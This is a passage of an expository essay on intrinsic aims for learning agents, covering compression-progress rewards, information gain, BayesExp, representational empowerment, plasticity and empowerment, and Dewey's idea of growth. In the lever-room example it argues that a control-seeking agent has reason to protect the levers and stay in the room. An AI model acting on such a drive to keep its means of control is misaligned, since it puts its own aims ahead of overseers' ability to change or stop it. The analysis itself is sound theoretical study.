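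In a related version, the agent earns a reward when its predictions improve. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 states of a lamp, at one bit each. If the lamp alternates between on and off, the agent may discover a rule that describes the whole record in 30 bits, which earns it a reward of 970. If the lamp follows coin tosses, no rule will shorten the record and the agent earns nothing. It also earns nothing from a lamp that is always off once it has noticed the pattern. Aslanides compares this reward to the utility of the surprise seeker, but the surprise seeker would keep watching a television that shows random noise, while this agent would gain nothing from it.

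Schmidhuber's agent can also learn by thinking. An ideal Bayesian agent draws every conclusion from its evidence at once, so it would learn nothing new from a mathematical proof. An agent with limited computing power may still find new patterns in old records, and Schmidhuber's reward encourages it to look for them.

The objection is that this reward favours whatever is easiest to learn rather than what matters most. A machine that kept producing new number puzzles, each solvable in a minute, could hold the agent's attention indefinitely. Finding the cause of a rare disease might take years of study, most of them without progress and so without reward. Schmidhuber answers by adding the reward for learning to external rewards. This is a reasonable way to build an agent, but learning is then no longer its ultimate aim.

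Information gain has a similar fault. Suppose 1,000 pebbles lie on a beach, each equally likely to be black or white underneath, and a patient needs to know whether a drug is safe. Turning over all the pebbles yields 1,000 bits, while testing the drug yields at most one. An agent that maximizes information gain and has time for only one task will turn over the pebbles. To prevent this, a designer would have to specify which questions matter, just as the designer of an empowerment agent has to specify which variables count.

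### When there is nothing left to learn

A knowledge-seeking agent in a finite, learnable world eventually completes its aim. Suppose a room contains ten levers and ten lamps, and each lever lights a different lamp. There are 3,628,800 ways to wire them, so the agent starts with 21.8 bits of uncertainty. The first pull gains 3.3 bits, the second 3.2, and so on. After nine pulls the agent knows all the wiring, and no further action has any value to it.

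An agent that wants control cannot light any particular lamp on purpose before its first pull, but after the ninth it can choose among all ten. This gives it 3.3 bits of usable control every time it acts, for as long as the levers work. It therefore has a reason to protect the levers and stay in the room, whereas the knowledge seeker would not care if the levers were destroyed.

Aslanides observed such a loss of purpose in the maze. Some agents used a model with exactly one dispenser, so they only had to find it. Others modelled each square separately, so finding one dispenser gave them no information about the remaining squares. The table gives the average share of the reachable maze that each type of agent visited in 200 steps.

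| Agent seeks | Knows there is one dispenser | Models each square separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77% | 99% |
| Surprise, −log ξ(e) | 66% | 73% |
| Improbable observations, −ξ(e) | 66% | 87% |

When there was one dispenser to find, the agent that sought information gain had nothing left to learn after finding it and then wandered at random. Some agents found the dispenser early by luck and so explored little. Agents that modelled each square separately still had more to learn, because even after *n* visits to an empty square they were only (n + 1)/(n + 2) sure that it was empty. How soon an agent runs out of things to learn therefore depends partly on which possibilities it considered at the start.

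The real world is so large that no agent is likely to finish learning about it, but the value of further learning can still fall very low, as it does for someone visiting the same empty square for the hundredth time. An agent also gains nothing by forgetting things in order to relearn them. Forgetting 3 bits lowers its utility by 3 bits, and relearning them only restores what it lost. A cruder design that rewarded gains without subtracting losses could give the agent a reason to forget.

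Completing an aim is usually not a problem, since someone who wants to climb a mountain can succeed and then do something else. But an agent that completes its ultimate aim has nothing else it wants to do. A designer can avoid this problem by making learning a temporary aim. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, explores only when it expects to gain more than a threshold amount of information, and otherwise seeks reward. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never stops exploring for good, but it spends a shrinking share of its time doing so.

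### Control over one's own knowledge

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose an aim that lies between learning and control. They apply empowerment to the agent's own knowledge and call the result representational empowerment, the term that Dai and colleagues also use. If Z is the agent's library of concepts and programs, ω is a series of changes it could make, and Z′ is the resulting library, then

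representational empowerment = max I(Z′; ω | Z),

where the maximum is over ways of choosing the changes. The value is high when the agent can turn its library into many different ones and predict what each change will do.

The main example is an agent that learns to play melodies. It has one program that moves a note up and another that moves it down, and it combines them into a single program that takes the direction as an input. It can also join a program for playing broken chords to one for repeating a pattern. A single program that could generate any melody would score badly, because small changes to it would have unpredictable results.

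This agent would still have something to do after learning the rules of its world, and its knowledge might transfer to another world. Zhou and colleagues compare an agent that builds a perfect wooden fortress in a forest with one that learns how to build, and imagine moving both to a desert. Their proposal still depends on tasks, because a new program becomes a candidate for the library only after it has proved useful for one.

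Control over one's knowledge also differs from learning, which requires an agent's beliefs to change in response to the world. Someone who could rearrange their beliefs at will would have great control over them, but the beliefs might all be false.

### Plasticity as the mirror of empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how far the world shapes an agent. They define *plasticity* as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Suppose the agent acts first in each exchange, so that the sequence is A₁, O₁, A₂, O₂ and so on. The information that flows each way over *n* exchanges is

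I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁),

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁).

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A → O) over the ways an agent could act, and plasticity is the maximum of I(O → A) over a set of environments. For a particular agent in a particular environment, there is nothing to maximise, so its empowerment is I(A → O) and its plasticity is I(O → A).

Like an agent, an environment receives symbols and sends symbols back, so one can treat it as an agent whose observations are the real agent's actions. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's bets is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

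The two flows also add up exactly to the total information that actions and observations share:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A).

Abel and colleagues call this a conservation law and prove a version for any two stretches of time. The law rules out any shared information beyond the two flows, but it does not fix the total.

Suppose an agent and a lamp can each show 0 or 1, and they have two exchanges. Every choice that does not copy an earlier symbol is a fair coin toss.

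| What happens | Empowerment | Plasticity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp copies the agent each time | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The agent's second symbol copies the lamp's first | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The agent's second symbol copies the lamp's first, and the lamp's second copies the agent's first | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Two binary symbols can carry at most 2 bits, so the total can never exceed 2. In general, over a window of *n* exchanges,

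empowerment + plasticity ≤ n log₂ m,

where *m* is the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. Abel and colleagues give the length of the window as its last step minus its first, but the table's example reaches 2 bits in two steps, so both end steps have to count. An agent that uses the whole capacity to control the lamp has none left for the lamp to influence it.

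A mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light, illustrates the tension. In the leftmost room a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and in the rightmost room the mouse decides. The mouse's share of the decisions rises steadily from left to right. Where it decides half the time, its choice of on or off carries 0.19 bits of information about the light's state. As the mouse moves right, it gains more control over the light but learns less from seeing it.

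But plasticity measures influence on action, which is not the same as learning. At the left end, a mouse that knew the coin was fair would learn nothing from the light, although its actions could still depend on every toss. Conversely, a person who reads all day and tells nobody may learn a lot without changing what they do. Abel and colleagues also consider a coin whose bias drifts over time. The mouse then has something to learn, but it can't learn it at the right end, where it never sees the results.

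Their measure also gives every agent zero plasticity in a fixed deterministic environment, because the environment could not have behaved otherwise. The room with the levers is such an environment once someone has wired it, yet the agent learns 21.8 bits there. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that zero plasticity may seem puzzling in such environments, and suggest measuring how observations influence an agent's memory or internal state instead.

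Because of this tension, an agent can't have the greatest possible plasticity and empowerment over the same window. But it can learn in the morning what the levers do and use them in the afternoon, or have some plasticity and some empowerment at once, as in the table's last row. In a random world it needs both, because an agent with no plasticity can only follow fixed plans, which can't correct for a gust of wind.

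### Growth without a further end

The philosopher John Dewey described an aim that combines learning with control. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that "there is nothing to which growth is relative save more growth". He defined education as reorganising experience so that it means more to us and we can better direct what we experience next.

Growth in this sense avoids some of the problems of seeking knowledge. It includes becoming better at learning, so finishing one subject prepares a person for others. Dewey also rejected the idea that children grow only to become adults, since adults should be growing too. Someone can value growing while they do it, so growth need not lead to the regress that Frankfurt described.

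Critics objected that growth needs a direction, because a person can grow as a burglar. In *Experience and Education* (1938), Dewey agreed that a burglar can become more skilled, but he thought we should ask "whether growth in this direction promotes or retards growth in general". Burglary fails this test if it cuts a person off from opportunities to develop in other ways. In 1916 he had made a similar point about criminal gangs, whose members share little except an interest in plunder and have few open dealings with other groups.

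The reply that crime stunts a criminal's growth is convincing for a burglar who spends his life hiding from the police and trusts nobody, but less convincing for a versatile fraudster who has to master accounting, chemistry and three languages. The fraudster may go on growing in more directions than an honest night watchman. Whether crime stunts a criminal is a question of fact, and in some cases it will not.

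Dewey's defenders could count the victims' growth as well. People who lose their savings or their trust in others have fewer opportunities to develop, so the fraud may reduce growth overall even if the fraudster flourishes. This reply is better and fits Dewey's concern with how groups deal with each other. But it changes the aim from one's own growth to everyone's, and a fraudster who cared only about their own growth would have no reason to accept the change. It also leaves out part of what is wrong with fraud, because stealing from someone is wrong even if losing the money teaches them a great deal.
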